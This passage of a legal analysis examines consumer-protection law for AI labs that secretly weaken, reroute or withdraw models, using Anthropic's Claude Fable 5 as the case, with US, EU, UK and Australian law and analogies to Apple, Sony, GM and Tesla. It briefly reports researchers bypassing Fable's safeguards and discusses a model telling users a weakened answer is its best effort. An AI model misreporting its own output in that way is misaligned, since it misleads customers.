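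Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that objections began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a tool for his work "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still let itself use the model for frontier research while sabotaging others. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, suggested that medical researchers would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

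Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and on 11 June it rewrote the system card to match. The revised card describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. It is unclear how much worse the answers were in the version customers used, but Anthropic's development records might show this in a lawsuit.

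Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison thought it should also have dropped. Anthropic has since added a similar restriction to Claude Opus 5.5, which falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* tells users that "all fallbacks are transparent".

### Whether the silence was misleading

Silence is riskiest for a seller when it makes the seller's other statements to customers half-truths. Anthropic's visible notices could have become half-truths, because users who saw a notice whenever a biology question went to Opus 4.8 would reasonably assume that an answer without a notice was Fable's best.

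Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had also told customers, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The statement appeared in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which explained that a lower default setting, a software bug and an instruction to write shorter answers had made Claude Code worse that spring. Anthropic could reasonably argue that readers would take the statement to be about cutting quality to save money, not about blocking work that its terms prohibit, but the statement contains no such exception. As in the Belong case, a statement that was accurate at first can mislead customers once the service changes.

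California law sometimes requires a seller to disclose a fact even if it has said nothing misleading. In LiMandri v. Judkins (1997), a state appeals court listed the situations in which silence can amount to fraud, including when only the seller knows a material fact or when it actively conceals one. Anthropic disclosed that it weakened some answers, so it would be hard to argue that it concealed the practice. However, it did conceal which answers it had weakened, and only Anthropic could know which they were.

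The omitted fact also has to be material. An AI engineer would want to know that a paid tool gives worse answers on AI engineering. A novelist probably wouldn't cancel a subscription over it, although some customers with no connection to AI research might object to a product that could give them deliberately worse answers without notice.

The figure of 0.03% of all customers' requests supports Anthropic less than it seems to, because the affected requests came mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affected about 30% or more of their requests. They probably sent more than average, so the true share was probably lower, but it may still have been a substantial part of their work.

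The small number of people affected is a bigger obstacle for a private class action than for the FTC. The reasonable consumer test depends on how many buyers could be misled, and every Fable customer could have held the same false belief about unmarked answers, even if few ever received a weakened one. The FTC could rely on that and on its presumption that a product's central characteristics are material. In a class action, however, almost everyone in the class would have lost nothing.

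Many of the organisations affected would also be poor plaintiffs under consumer law, because they were businesses and some were using Claude for work that Anthropic's terms forbid. Anthropic could have refused to help them at all, but that did not give it the right to secretly weaken its answers and charge the full price. The best claimant might be a student who trains small language models as a hobby, breaks none of Anthropic's terms, and got a weakened answer because the safeguard wrongly flagged the request.

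Even that student would have lost little, because a $200-a-month plan costs less than $7 a day and Anthropic used the hidden safeguard for only a few days. This may be why no lawsuit, regulatory complaint or legal analysis about it appears to have become public by early December 2026.

Customers have complained about related problems. *Consumer Protection Complaint* (Lee, 2025), a complaint to the FTC published six months before Fable 5 existed, alleges that Anthropic marketed Claude for creative writing without disclosing important limits. In August 2026, *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (Drecksler, 2026) reported on a lawsuit by Isabelo Pascual over the faults in Claude Code that spring and over session limits that ran out faster at busy times. Pascual complains that Anthropic reset and later raised its usage limits but refunded nobody. If a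 court finds that subscribers can recover money for weeks of accidentally poor answers, a lab will find it harder to argue that deliberately poor answers caused them no loss.

### Disclosure in a 319-page document

Anthropic described the safeguard in the system card on launch day, so it could say that it didn't hide the practice. But a buyer would have little reason to look there for limits on the product. The system card is a 319-page technical report, and in its launch announcement Anthropic directed readers to it for an alignment assessment and a "detailed suite of other safety and capabilities tests".

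In Kahn v. Anthropic, Judge Tse was not persuaded by an explanation two links away from the sales page. A paragraph in a system card, which most subscribers have never heard of, is even less likely to correct their beliefs. EU law treats material information as omitted if the trader hides it or presents it unclearly. Publishing a system card also does not meet either of the Digital Content Directive's stricter requirements for a service that falls short of what consumers can reasonably expect. The seller must specifically inform the consumer of the shortfall, and the consumer must expressly and separately accept it when signing up.

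Anthropic's best reply is that the people most affected do read system cards. AI researchers found the paragraph within hours, and a court might take that into account if it considers how a targeted group would understand the product. But a researcher who had read the whole card would not know whether a given answer had been weakened.

### Fewer false positives

Anthropic defended its original choice on practical grounds in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can see when they have triggered a visible safeguard and can probe for its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly and interfere with very few innocent requests. This is a serious argument, because a broad safeguard lowers quality for customers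 whose innocent requests it flags by mistake.

Tests show how much customers can lose to Fable 5's visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. On graduate-level science questions given by the firm Vals AI, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures.

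Anthropic's own results on a set of programming tasks show the effect on ordinary paid work:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, which fell back in 20.9% of attempts | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

The unrestricted model beat Opus by 5.3 points, but the public version beat it by only 1.6, so the safeguards removed about 70% of the improvement on this test. Most of the fallbacks in these tests probably had nothing to do with AI development, but they show the kind of performance loss Anthropic hoped to avoid by keeping its AI development safeguard narrow and hidden.

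Later evidence weakens the argument. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives. By September, the company was listing frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It gave no figures, but the need to choose between secrecy and frequent mistakes seems to have been partly temporary. A lab that needed three more months to build a precise visible safeguard could have refused these requests in the meantime or released the model later.

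Even if hiding a safeguard reduces false positives, that benefit is not directly relevant to the US test for deception. It could count under the unfairness test, where Anthropic could argue that a narrow safeguard did not affect many of its customers. The FTC could reply that the few affected customers had no way to avoid the harm.

### A general warning without individual notices

As a middle course, a lab might warn buyers clearly that it limits some answers but not mark which ones. Anthropic's original policy was close to this, but the company put the warning where few buyers would see it. A prominent warning would keep the main safety benefit, since nobody could tell from a particular answer whether the safeguard had limited it.

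A recent ruling gives this approach some support. The FTC sued Uber over its Uber One subscription, and in 2026 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the case. Uber had promised members "$0 delivery fees" on eligible orders. It was somewhat hard to find out which orders were eligible, but the judge treated "eligible" as a clear qualifier and found that the FTC had not plausibly shown the promise to be misleading, according to *FTC mostly succeeds in avoiding dismissal of claims against Uber* (2026). He let the FTC continue its challenge to another promise, of $25 in savings, which did not account for the subscription's price. A short, visible qualifier can therefore be enough even if it leaves the details unclear.

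A warning about weakened AI answers has to be more specific than one about an Uber delivery fee, because the customer sees the fee before ordering but may never discover that an answer was weakened. If the seller of the example plan writes "some answers may be limited" beside its slogan, a buyer would probably think the model sometimes refuses, and would still trust the answers it gives. The seller would do better to write "This model gives reduced help with building large AI systems, and we do not mark the answers affected." An AI engineer could then buy a different product, and a novelist could ignore the warning.

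The second version would probably defeat most American claims that the plan's advertising was misleading. It would also help defend against a claim of unfairness, because customers can avoid a harm they know about. In the EU, the seller might still need each consumer's separate acceptance. Customers who signed up before the warning appeared would need to hear about it directly.

A model whose answers are secretly weakened could also give customers false information about the product, for example if it tells a customer who asks that an answer is its best effort. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a passenger about refunds. A lab that secretly weakens answers would need to make sure that its model never denies the weakening, which is difficult when users can phrase the question however they like.

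### Apple's slowed iPhones

Apple also weakened a product for a protective reason without telling customers. From 2015, owners of some iPhones reported that their phones shut down without warning even when the battery was more than 30% charged. Apple released software updates that slowed phones with ageing batteries. According to Courthouse News, Apple said the updates were meant to prevent the shutdowns and make the phones last longer. The owners who sued said Apple had never asked their permission.

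Apple confirmed the practice only after customers noticed it. It apologised and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, but still had to pay in several countries.

| Who brought the case | Result |
|---|---|
| American owners, in a class action | Settlement of $310 million to $500 million, agreed in 2020 |
| American states | Settlement of $113 million, 2020 |
| France's consumer protection authority | €25 million, 2020, for a misleading omission |
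| Italy's competition authority | Fines of €10 million, 2018 |

The class settlement offered $25 for each iPhone, and the owners' expert had estimated the maximum loss at $46, according to Claims Journal's *Apple to Pay Up to $500 Million to Settle U.S. Lawsuit* (2020). A federal appeals court made the trial judge review the deal more strictly, and he approved it again in February 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple $310 Million iPhone Battery Deal Gets Judge's Nod Again* (2023) reported. After the last appeals ended, AARP's *Three Years After Settlement, Owners of Old iPhones to get $65* estimated payments of about $65 each.

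Fortune (2020) reported that Apple did not admit wrongdoing in its settlement with the states, so neither American settlement shows that it broke the law. But the terms of the states' settlement show what the states thought was missing. According to the California Attorney General, Apple had to notify affected customers whenever an update materially slowed their phones, publish a clear explanation, and show the battery's condition in the phone's settings. The terms did not forbid Apple to slow phones. In June, Anthropic likewise kept its restriction but stopped keeping it secret.

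Apple had a better excuse in one respect than a lab that secretly weakens answers to slow down other AI developers. Apple slowed phones partly to benefit their owners, who would rather have a slow phone than one that shuts off, while the lab's customer gets no benefit from a weakened answer. But Apple did more harm in other respects. It changed phones that people owned, while a lab changes a service on its own computers. Because Apple kept silent, some owners may also have bought a new phone when they only needed a $79 battery. A customer who receives a secretly weakened answer might similarly pay for more attempts or a more expensive plan, with no chance of a better result.

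### Who pays for a fallback answer

Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the price of the model that wrote it. It may also charge for the request its safeguards blocked. When Fable 5 launched, API customers paid nothing for a request refused before the model produced any output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company has since changed this rule.

| What happened | What an API customer pays |
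|---|---|
| Blocked before any output, for cybersecurity | Nothing |
| Blocked before any output, for biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The normal price of reading the request |
| Blocked partway through an answer | The request and the text already produced |
| A weaker model then answers | The weaker model's price, in addition to any charge above |

Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. Charging makes probing more expensive without hiding anything from customers, which further weakens the case for secret safeguards. But it makes innocent customers pay for Anthropic's mistakes. For example, a strong model might cost $10 to read a million tokens and a weaker one $5. If the safeguard wrongly blocks a biologist's request containing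 100,000 tokens of harmless data, the biologist pays $1 for the refusal and 50 cents for the weaker model to read the same data, plus the price of its answer.

Anthropic does give a credit for switching models, but it would not cover the biologist's $1. AI companies store text that a model has already processed, so that the customer can pay less when the model uses it again. Each model has its own store, so a customer who switches models would normally pay to fill a second one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit that removes only this extra cost. Anthropic applies it automatically in most setups, but customers who program their own retries must claim it within five minutes. Anthropic gives no credit for refusals by Claude Haiku 5.5 or for requests sent in batches.

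Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes similar rules for the apps. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so these charges presumably reduce their usage allowance or any extra credits they have bought.

A lab that charged the stronger model's price for the weaker model's answer could be breaching its contract or making a false statement about price, even if a fallback notice told the customer which model had answered. The customer's loss would be easy to prove, because it is the difference between two published prices. Anthropic avoids this problem by billing each model at its own rate.

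Silent weakening makes accurate billing almost impossible. When Anthropic secretly weakened Fable's answers, Fable was still the model answering, and Anthropic had published no price for a weakened version. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers feared they had spent tokens and money on such answers. Anthropic could not have discounted individual answers without revealing which ones it had weakened. A lab that wants to keep the weakening secret has to charge full price or spread a refund across the whole bill so that nobody can trace it to particular answers.

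Flat-rate plans have a different weakness. Suppose the example plan's seller also offers the weaker model on its $20 plan. A toxicologist pays $200 a month for the strong model but gets the weaker one for most of the working day. The toxicologist sees a notice every time and never receives a misleading bill, but the extra $180 a month goes mostly toward a model that rarely answers. The toxicologist learns this from the notices only after the first payment, so the seller needs to tell buyers in such fields how often they may get the weaker model before they subscribe.

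## Restricting or withdrawing a model after customers have paid

A lab can also remove a model from a plan, or restrict it more tightly, after the customer has paid. The customer then has a different complaint from someone who never had the model, because the advertising may have been true when they paid. The dispute is mainly about whether the lab was allowed to change the deal.

The lab will usually rely on a variation clause, a contract term that lets the seller change the service after the customer has signed up. American courts mostly enforce these clauses if the wording is clear enough. European law restricts them much more. Judges in Seattle and Munich have reached opposite results on the same change to Amazon's Prime Video.

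### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew it from every customer that Friday. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The letter ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

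Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it also cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover. An American subscriber could argue that Anthropic chose to do this, though it is hard to see what else the company could have done that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A lab with such controls could keep serving customers whom an order did not cover, and would find it harder to justify cutting them off.

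The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested the method and found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. It apologised to customers, called the order a misunderstanding and said a narrow bypass should not be a reason to recall a commercial model. Anthropic therefore opposed this safety withdrawal. Whether a government order excuses a lab from its contracts is a separate question from what those contracts allow.

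The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Sobhan (2026) added in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Fable was slightly different when it returned. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8. A programmer who had paid for Fable in June therefore got answers from Opus 4.8 more often than before.

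The terms on which Pro subscribers could use the model also changed several times that summer:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 on the $20 Pro plan |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Included at no extra cost, with a planned end date of 22 June |
| 12 June | Withdrawn |
| 1 July | Restored for up to half of the weekly allowance, until 7 July |
| 8 July | Included period extended to 12 July after complaints, and later to 19 July |
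| 20 July | Available only for usage credits, which subscribers buy separately |

Android Authority (2026) reported the complaints that led to the first extension. Subscribers who stayed until 19 July had Fable for about 22 days in total, more than the 14 Anthropic announced at launch. In July, however, they could spend only half their allowance on it. Subscribers who cancelled in June had it for less than four days.

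When the included period ended, Anthropic gave Pro subscribers a one-time credit. They could spend it on any model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* put it at $100, or five months of Pro fees. Max subscribers kept Fable as a standard part of their plan, but could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. That allowance also shrank by a third on the same day because a temporary bonus ended. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had found demand for Fable hard to manage. Subscribers lost the model for 18 full days in June because of the government order, but a shortage of capacity seems to explain most of the limits in July.

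It is less clear what Anthropic refunded. It offered no refunds in either of its June announcements. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) cites a Forbes report that people who upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get a prorated refund if they cancelled by 20 June, but notes that no Anthropic page confirmed this. Under its general refund policy, Anthropic prorates refunds by use and refers people who subscribed through an iPhone to Apple.

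The blogger geekorthodox writes in *Fable 5 Access Suspended* that he joined Pro mainly to try Fable and found it gone the next morning. He had already been disappointed to learn that his plan would include the model only until 22 June. Given that notice, his contract probably entitled him to about ten more days of Fable, which Anthropic more than made up in July if he was still subscribed.

### The Perplexity lawsuit

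Two users sued Perplexity, which sells an AI search and research service, over cuts to the service that no government had ordered. They filed the proposed class action in the federal court for Northern California on 17 June 2026. *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* (Konnath, 2026) reported their allegation that the company draws customers into fixed-term contracts and then "dramatically" reduces the service partway through without notice. According to the Daily Journal, they say that Perplexity cut access to Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, on the $20 Pro plan. They also accuse it of sending questions to less capable models without properly telling customers.

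It is unclear how far the case has progressed. The fixed terms could make it a useful test, because a customer who has paid for a year can't respond to a cut in service by withholding the next month's payment. Isabelo Pascual's suit against Anthropic raises a similar issue for shorter periods, since the company tightened its peak-hour session limits on 26 March, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action* (2026).

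Neither Perplexity's users nor Pascual appears to be challenging a safety decision. But if they win because a company cut a paid service without enough notice, a lab that restricts a model for safety reasons would face the same precedent.

### Variation clauses in American law

An American court starts with what the contract allows. Suppose the terms of the example plan include "We may add or remove models at any time." The seller removes the strongest model in the plan's second month because testers found that it can break into hospital networks.

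The implied covenant of good faith, which a subscriber might invoke first, limits how a party may use its discretion. In California, whose law governs many AI companies' contracts, the covenant seldom overrides a power that the contract expressly grants. In Carma Developers v. Marathon (1992), a commercial lease let the landlord end the tenancy if the tenant asked to sublet, and then keep the profit from a new tenant. The landlord did so, and the California Supreme Court found no breach of good faith because the lease expressly allowed it.

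Courts make an exception when a contract would otherwise contain an illusory promise, which leaves the party making it free to do nothing. If a seller agrees to provide "whatever we choose, if anything" for $200 a month, it has promised nothing, and the contract may not bind anyone. Judges often uphold such a contract by requiring the seller to use its discretion in good faith.

The exception is narrow, as Third Story Music v. Waits (1995) shows. A Warner company had the right to market recordings by the singer Tom Waits or to refrain from marketing them, and it turned down a proposed compilation album because Waits objected. The owner of a share in the royalties sued and lost in a state appeals court. Warner's side had guaranteed a minimum payment, so its promise had value even if it never sold a record. The seller of the example plan could likewise argue that its promise has value because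 subscribers still have all its other models.

A company must also use its contractual discretion honestly. Warner Bros. had a contract with the director Sondra Locke that let it accept or reject her film proposals. She produced evidence that it had decided in advance to reject everything she brought. In Locke v. Warner Bros. (1997), the appeals court held that the studio could turn down a film it disliked but could not reject her work without considering it. By the same reasoning, a lab with a clause that allows it to withdraw models "for safety reasons" might breach the covenant if it withdrew one to save computing power. A clause that required no reason would carry less legal risk, so American labs have an incentive to write one, even though that kind of clause works worst in Europe.

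Other rulings limit what a seller can change and how. Bank of America's credit card contract had a clause letting it change the terms, and the bank relied on this clause to impose arbitration through leaflets in customers' bills. In Badie v. Bank of America (1998), a California court held that the bank could not use the clause to add a subject the original contract had never covered. This ruling would not help the example plan's subscriber much, since anyone who buys a plan with several models expects the list to change. Douglas v. Talk America (2007) may help more. The Ninth Circuit held that a phone customer wasn't bound by new terms the company had only posted on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking.

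A clause that lets the seller change the terms without limit can also hurt the seller. In Harris v. Blockbuster (2009), a federal court in Texas held that the video rental company's promise to arbitrate was illusory because Blockbuster could change the terms whenever it wanted, including for disputes that had already begun. The court refused to enforce the arbitration clause, so Blockbuster had to defend itself in court.

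The subscriber's best contract argument may be that the seller made a specific promise. Anthropic, for example, promises Max customers the Fable models but also warns that plans can change. When two terms conflict, California courts generally prefer the specific one to the general one, and they interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A court might decide that the company could change the plan at renewal but not during a year the customer had already paid for. It might also find no conflict, since the company can list what a plan includes today and still warn that the list may change. Judge Tse has dismissed, for now, Kahn's claim about limits tightened during a billing period, which suggests that general complaints of unfairness won't be enough.

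### The EU's rules on changes to digital services

Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770) probably applies when a lab restricts or withdraws a model that customers have paid for. It covers digital services supplied over a period of time, when the seller changes the service beyond what is necessary to keep it up to the required standard. A lab might argue that the withdrawal is a security update and so falls outside the article. The directive does list security among the qualities consumers can expect, but it also lists continuity and functionality, and "security" seems to mean the security of the customer's service, not that of a third party, such as a hospital that another user might attack with the model.

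**A valid reason in the contract.** The contract must allow the change and state a valid reason for it beforehand. The directive's preamble mentions a new technical environment, a rise in the number of users and "other important operational reasons". Evidence that a model can break into hospital computer systems ought to qualify, although no court seems to have ruled on it. A clause such as "We may add or remove models at any time" gives no reason. Similarly, Anthropic's terms for one of its promotional offers let it "modify, suspend, or end" the offer at any time, and the only reason they mention is to correct errors. A clause like that would probably fail in a European subscription contract.

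The seller can't charge the customer for the change. It could remove the dangerous model, but it couldn't keep the model in the app and charge existing subscribers extra for it. If Anthropic had sold the Pro plan as including Fable 5, its move of the model to usage credits would be open to challenge on this ground. Anthropic's defence would be that it had said from the start that the inclusion was temporary.

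The seller must tell the customer about the change in clear and comprehensible terms. A seller that wrote only "We've updated our model line-up" would not be telling subscribers that the strongest model had been removed.

**Advance notice and a right to leave.** If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the seller must also notify the customer reasonably in advance, by email or in another form the customer can keep. The notice must include a description of the change, its date and an explanation of the customer's right to end the contract. The customer can then leave free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The seller doesn't have to offer this exit if it lets the customer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost, but a lab can't do that with a model it considers too dangerous to run.

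Whether a change's negative effect is "minor" depends on the service and what people use it for. If the seller removes one of six similar models, few subscribers could cancel on that ground. If it removes the strongest model from the example plan, nearly all of them probably could.

Advance notice is the hardest of these requirements for a lab to meet in an emergency. Article 19 has no exception for urgent changes. Anthropic received its order late on a Friday and complied that night. A court might accept very short notice as reasonable in the circumstances, but the lab would still have to give it before withdrawing the model.

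A customer who leaves gets back the part of any prepayment that covers the remaining period. If the seller has not met the conditions, the customer can instead treat the service as breaching the contract. The customer can then have the seller fix the service, pay a lower price, or end the contract if the defect is more than minor. A court could not sensibly order a lab to restore a dangerous model, so most subscribers would ask for a lower price. For a $20 monthly plan that lost Fable for 18 of 30 days, the reduction could not exceed $12 and would be much smaller in practice, because the other models kept working.

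### Unfair terms

Article 19 covers the change itself, and the EU's older Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers the contract clause that permits it. A term that the consumer did not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes terms that let the seller change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, and terms that let the seller change the product's characteristics without a valid reason.

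The list makes an exception for open-ended contracts. A seller may reserve the right to change their terms if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to end the contract. This exception helps the seller of a rolling monthly plan but not of a one-year plan. It also covers only changes to the contract's terms. The entry on product characteristics, which fits the removal of a model better, has no such exception.

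An unfair term does not bind the consumer, and courts may not simply rewrite it into a fair one. A lab that claims the right to change anything could therefore lose the right to make even the changes that a narrower clause would have allowed. In RWE Vertrieb (2013), a German gas supplier had raised prices under a clause that did not explain when it could do so. The EU's Court of Justice held that customers must be able to foresee changes from clear criteria, and that they must be able to use a right to cancel in practice. The gas customers may have had no other supplier. AI subscribers usually have several, but those who have built months of work around one model might still find it hard to switch.

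### The United Kingdom and Australia

British law reaches a similar result. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 lists the same two kinds of variation clause among terms that may be unfair, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The act also makes information that the seller must give before the sale, such as the main characteristics of a service, part of the contract, and the seller can't change it later unless the consumer expressly agrees. A lab would argue that subscribers agreed when they accepted the variation clause, and a subscriber would reply that agreeing in advance to any change is not express agreement to this one. The subscriber's argument seems closer to the purpose of the rule, though no British court has yet applied the rule to an AI plan.

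The act has separate rules for digital content and for services, and a chatbot subscription has features of both. If the plan counts as digital content, the seller may update it under the contract as long as it still matches its description. Removing a model named in that description would breach this condition.

Under Australian law, a term in a standard contract is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance, would cause detriment, and is not reasonably necessary to protect the seller's legitimate interests. The court presumes that the term isn't necessary unless the seller proves otherwise. The statute's examples of potentially unfair terms include one that lets the seller unilaterally change the characteristics of what it supplies. In 2022 the Federal Court found dozens of terms in Fujifilm's contracts with small businesses unfair, including some that let the company make changes unilaterally.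 Since November 2023, a business that uses an unfair term can also face a penalty.

An Australian judge would probably accept that a lab has a legitimate interest in withdrawing a dangerous model. The lab would find it harder to show that it needs a power to remove any model for any reason and keep a year's fees. A judge might treat the removal power and the right to keep the fees differently if the lab had written them as separate terms.

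### Advertisements on Prime Video

At the start of 2024, Amazon began showing advertisements during Prime Video films and programmes in both the United States and Germany. Members who wanted to keep watching without them had to pay an extra $2.99 a month in the United States or €2.99 in Germany.

In Napoleon v. Amazon, American members who had paid for a year in advance sued in Seattle. Amazon's terms prevented it from raising the membership fee during a paid term, and the members argued that the $2.99 charge amounted to a fee increase. Judge Barbara Rothstein dismissed the case because she found that Amazon had changed a benefit, which its terms allowed, and had not raised the fee.

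Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, challenged the email in which Amazon announced the advertisements. The Munich regional court ruled for vzbv on 16 December 2025. It found that the email misled customers by implying that Amazon was entitled to make the change unilaterally, when neither Amazon's terms nor German law, including its version of Article 19, gave it that right. The court ordered Amazon to send the affected customers a correction. Amazon could still appeal.

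| | Seattle | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Members, who wanted money | A consumer organisation, which wanted Amazon to stop and correct its email |
| How the judges approached the change | Amazon could make it unless the contract prevented it | Amazon could not make it unless the contract or the law permitted it |
| What advertisement-free viewing was | A benefit that Amazon could modify | Part of what customers had agreed to buy |
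| Result | Dismissed | Amazon lost |

The two claims followed different procedures, which partly explains their different outcomes. vzbv did not have to prove that anyone lost money. Customers who want refunds must rely on a separate collective action, which the consumer centre in the German state of Saxony brought to recover the €2.99 a month. Still, the two countries' legal starting points differ so much that a lab should expect the same variation clause to protect it in one country and fail in the other.

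Amazon put advertisements into its service to make money and offered to remove them for a fee. A lab that removed a model from the example plan to protect hospitals, and didn't offer it back at a higher price, would be in a better position in one respect, because a German court could accept its reason as valid. But the lab would need to have written that reason into the contract, and it would still have to let customers leave. A lab that removed the model from the $200 plan and sold it on a new $500 plan the following week would look much more like Amazon.

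The Munich case also shows that the announcement itself can break the law. If a lab emails European subscribers that it is "exercising its right" to remove a model when it has no such right, the email is a misleading statement, in addition to any breach of contract.

### Consoles and car batteries

Makers of other products have removed functions for security or safety after people had bought them.

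Sony's PlayStation 3 originally had a function called OtherOS that let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. In April 2010, a few months after a hacker announced that he had broken into the console's protected systems, Sony removed the function in a software update, citing security concerns. Owners could refuse the update, but those who did could no longer play online. Sony's licence warned that updates might cause "some loss of functionality". A federal judge dismissed the owners' lawsuit in 2011, but the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in 2014. Sony settled in 2018 for $3.75 million, with owners who filed claims to be paid up to $65 each.

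General Motors had a stronger safety reason for restricting its Chevrolet Bolt electric cars, because some of their batteries had caught fire. In November 2020 it recalled about 51,000 of the cars in the United States and had dealers install software that stopped them charging beyond 90%. Owners lost range until the company found a better fix, which for many was a new battery. In 2024 General Motors and its battery suppliers from the South Korean group LG agreed to pay $150 million to settle a class action. Owners could get $700 or $1,400, depending on which repair they had received.

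Tesla issued an update in May 2019 that limited the batteries of some older Model S cars, after fires in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It called the update a precaution. The update cut the maximum voltage by about 10% for three months and by less for about seven more, until another update began to reverse the limit. Tesla paid $1.5 million in 2021 to settle an American class action over 1,743 cars, or about $625 an owner. In Norway that year, a conciliation board ordered it to pay more than 30 owners the equivalent of about $16,000 each. Tesla had not responded to the complaint, so the Norwegian figure is a poor guide to what a court would award after hearing both sides.

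| Product | What the company removed | Reason it gave | Payment in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony PlayStation 3 | The ability to run Linux | Security of the console | $3.75 million |
| Chevrolet Bolt | 10% of the battery's charge | Fires | $150 million |
| Tesla Model S | About 10% of maximum voltage at first | Precaution after fires | $1.5 million |

All three American cases ended in settlements, but they show that a real danger doesn't stop customers from suing or companies from paying. Bolt owners complained that they had paid for range they no longer had, and that the battery had been defective from the start. They had little reason to object to General Motors limiting the charge, since otherwise the car might catch fire in the garage.

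An AI subscriber has a weaker claim than the car owners in that respect. The battery was defective because it could hurt its owner, but a model that can break into hospital networks works well for the person who pays for it. The lab has therefore taken away something that worked, rather than disabling part of a faulty product. Sony's case is closer, since Linux harmed no PlayStation owner and Sony removed it over what a few users might do with the console. But Sony's customers had bought the console outright, while the subscriber to the example plan has paid only for access over a limited time.

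### Monthly and annual subscribers to the example plan

Suppose the seller of the example plan also offers a year's subscription for $2,000, paid in advance. Its page names the strongest model as part of the plan, and its terms include the sentence "We may add or remove models at any time." One subscriber pays $200 a month, and another pays for the year. Two months after both sign up, ten days into the monthly subscriber's current 30-day period, the seller finds the danger to hospitals. It removes the model overnight, emails everyone the next morning and offers no refunds.

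In the United States, the monthly subscriber can cancel before the next payment. The remaining 20 days cost about $133, but the other models still work, so the loss is less than that. A court would probably find no breach of good faith, because the clause clearly allows the removal and the seller has a genuine reason for it. Few people would sue over this amount.

The American annual subscriber has paid about $1,667 for the ten remaining months. The same clause applies, so the claim might still fail, but the argument that the seller promised a specific model for a specific year is much stronger. It is stronger still if the annual plan's page presented the model as a reason to commit for a year. A judge who found the clause unclear could interpret it against the seller and hold that it covers only future periods.

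In the EU, the clause would probably fail for both subscribers because it gives no valid reason. The seller also sent its email too late. Either subscriber could end the contract and recover money, about $133 for the monthly subscriber and $1,667 for the annual one. The annual subscriber could instead stay and ask for a lower price. If the plan were worth a quarter less without its best model, the reduction would be about $417.

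If the clause had allowed the seller to withdraw a model on evidence that it could cause serious harm, and the seller had managed to give adequate notice, the withdrawal would have been lawful. The annual subscriber in the EU could not then have kept the subscription and demanded a discount. The subscriber could still have left within 30 days and recovered the $1,667, because that right depends on how much worse the service has become, not on whether the seller had a good reason.

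British and Australian subscribers fall somewhere in between. Neither country gives them a clear statutory right like the one in Article 19 to leave within 30 days of a change. They would first have to show that the clause was unfair or that the named model was a binding part of the deal. The annual subscriber would have a stronger case than the monthly one in both countries, because a clause that lets the seller cut the service and keep ten months' money creates a clearer imbalance than one that costs the customer the rest of a month.

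## Subscription disclosure, renewal and cancellation rules

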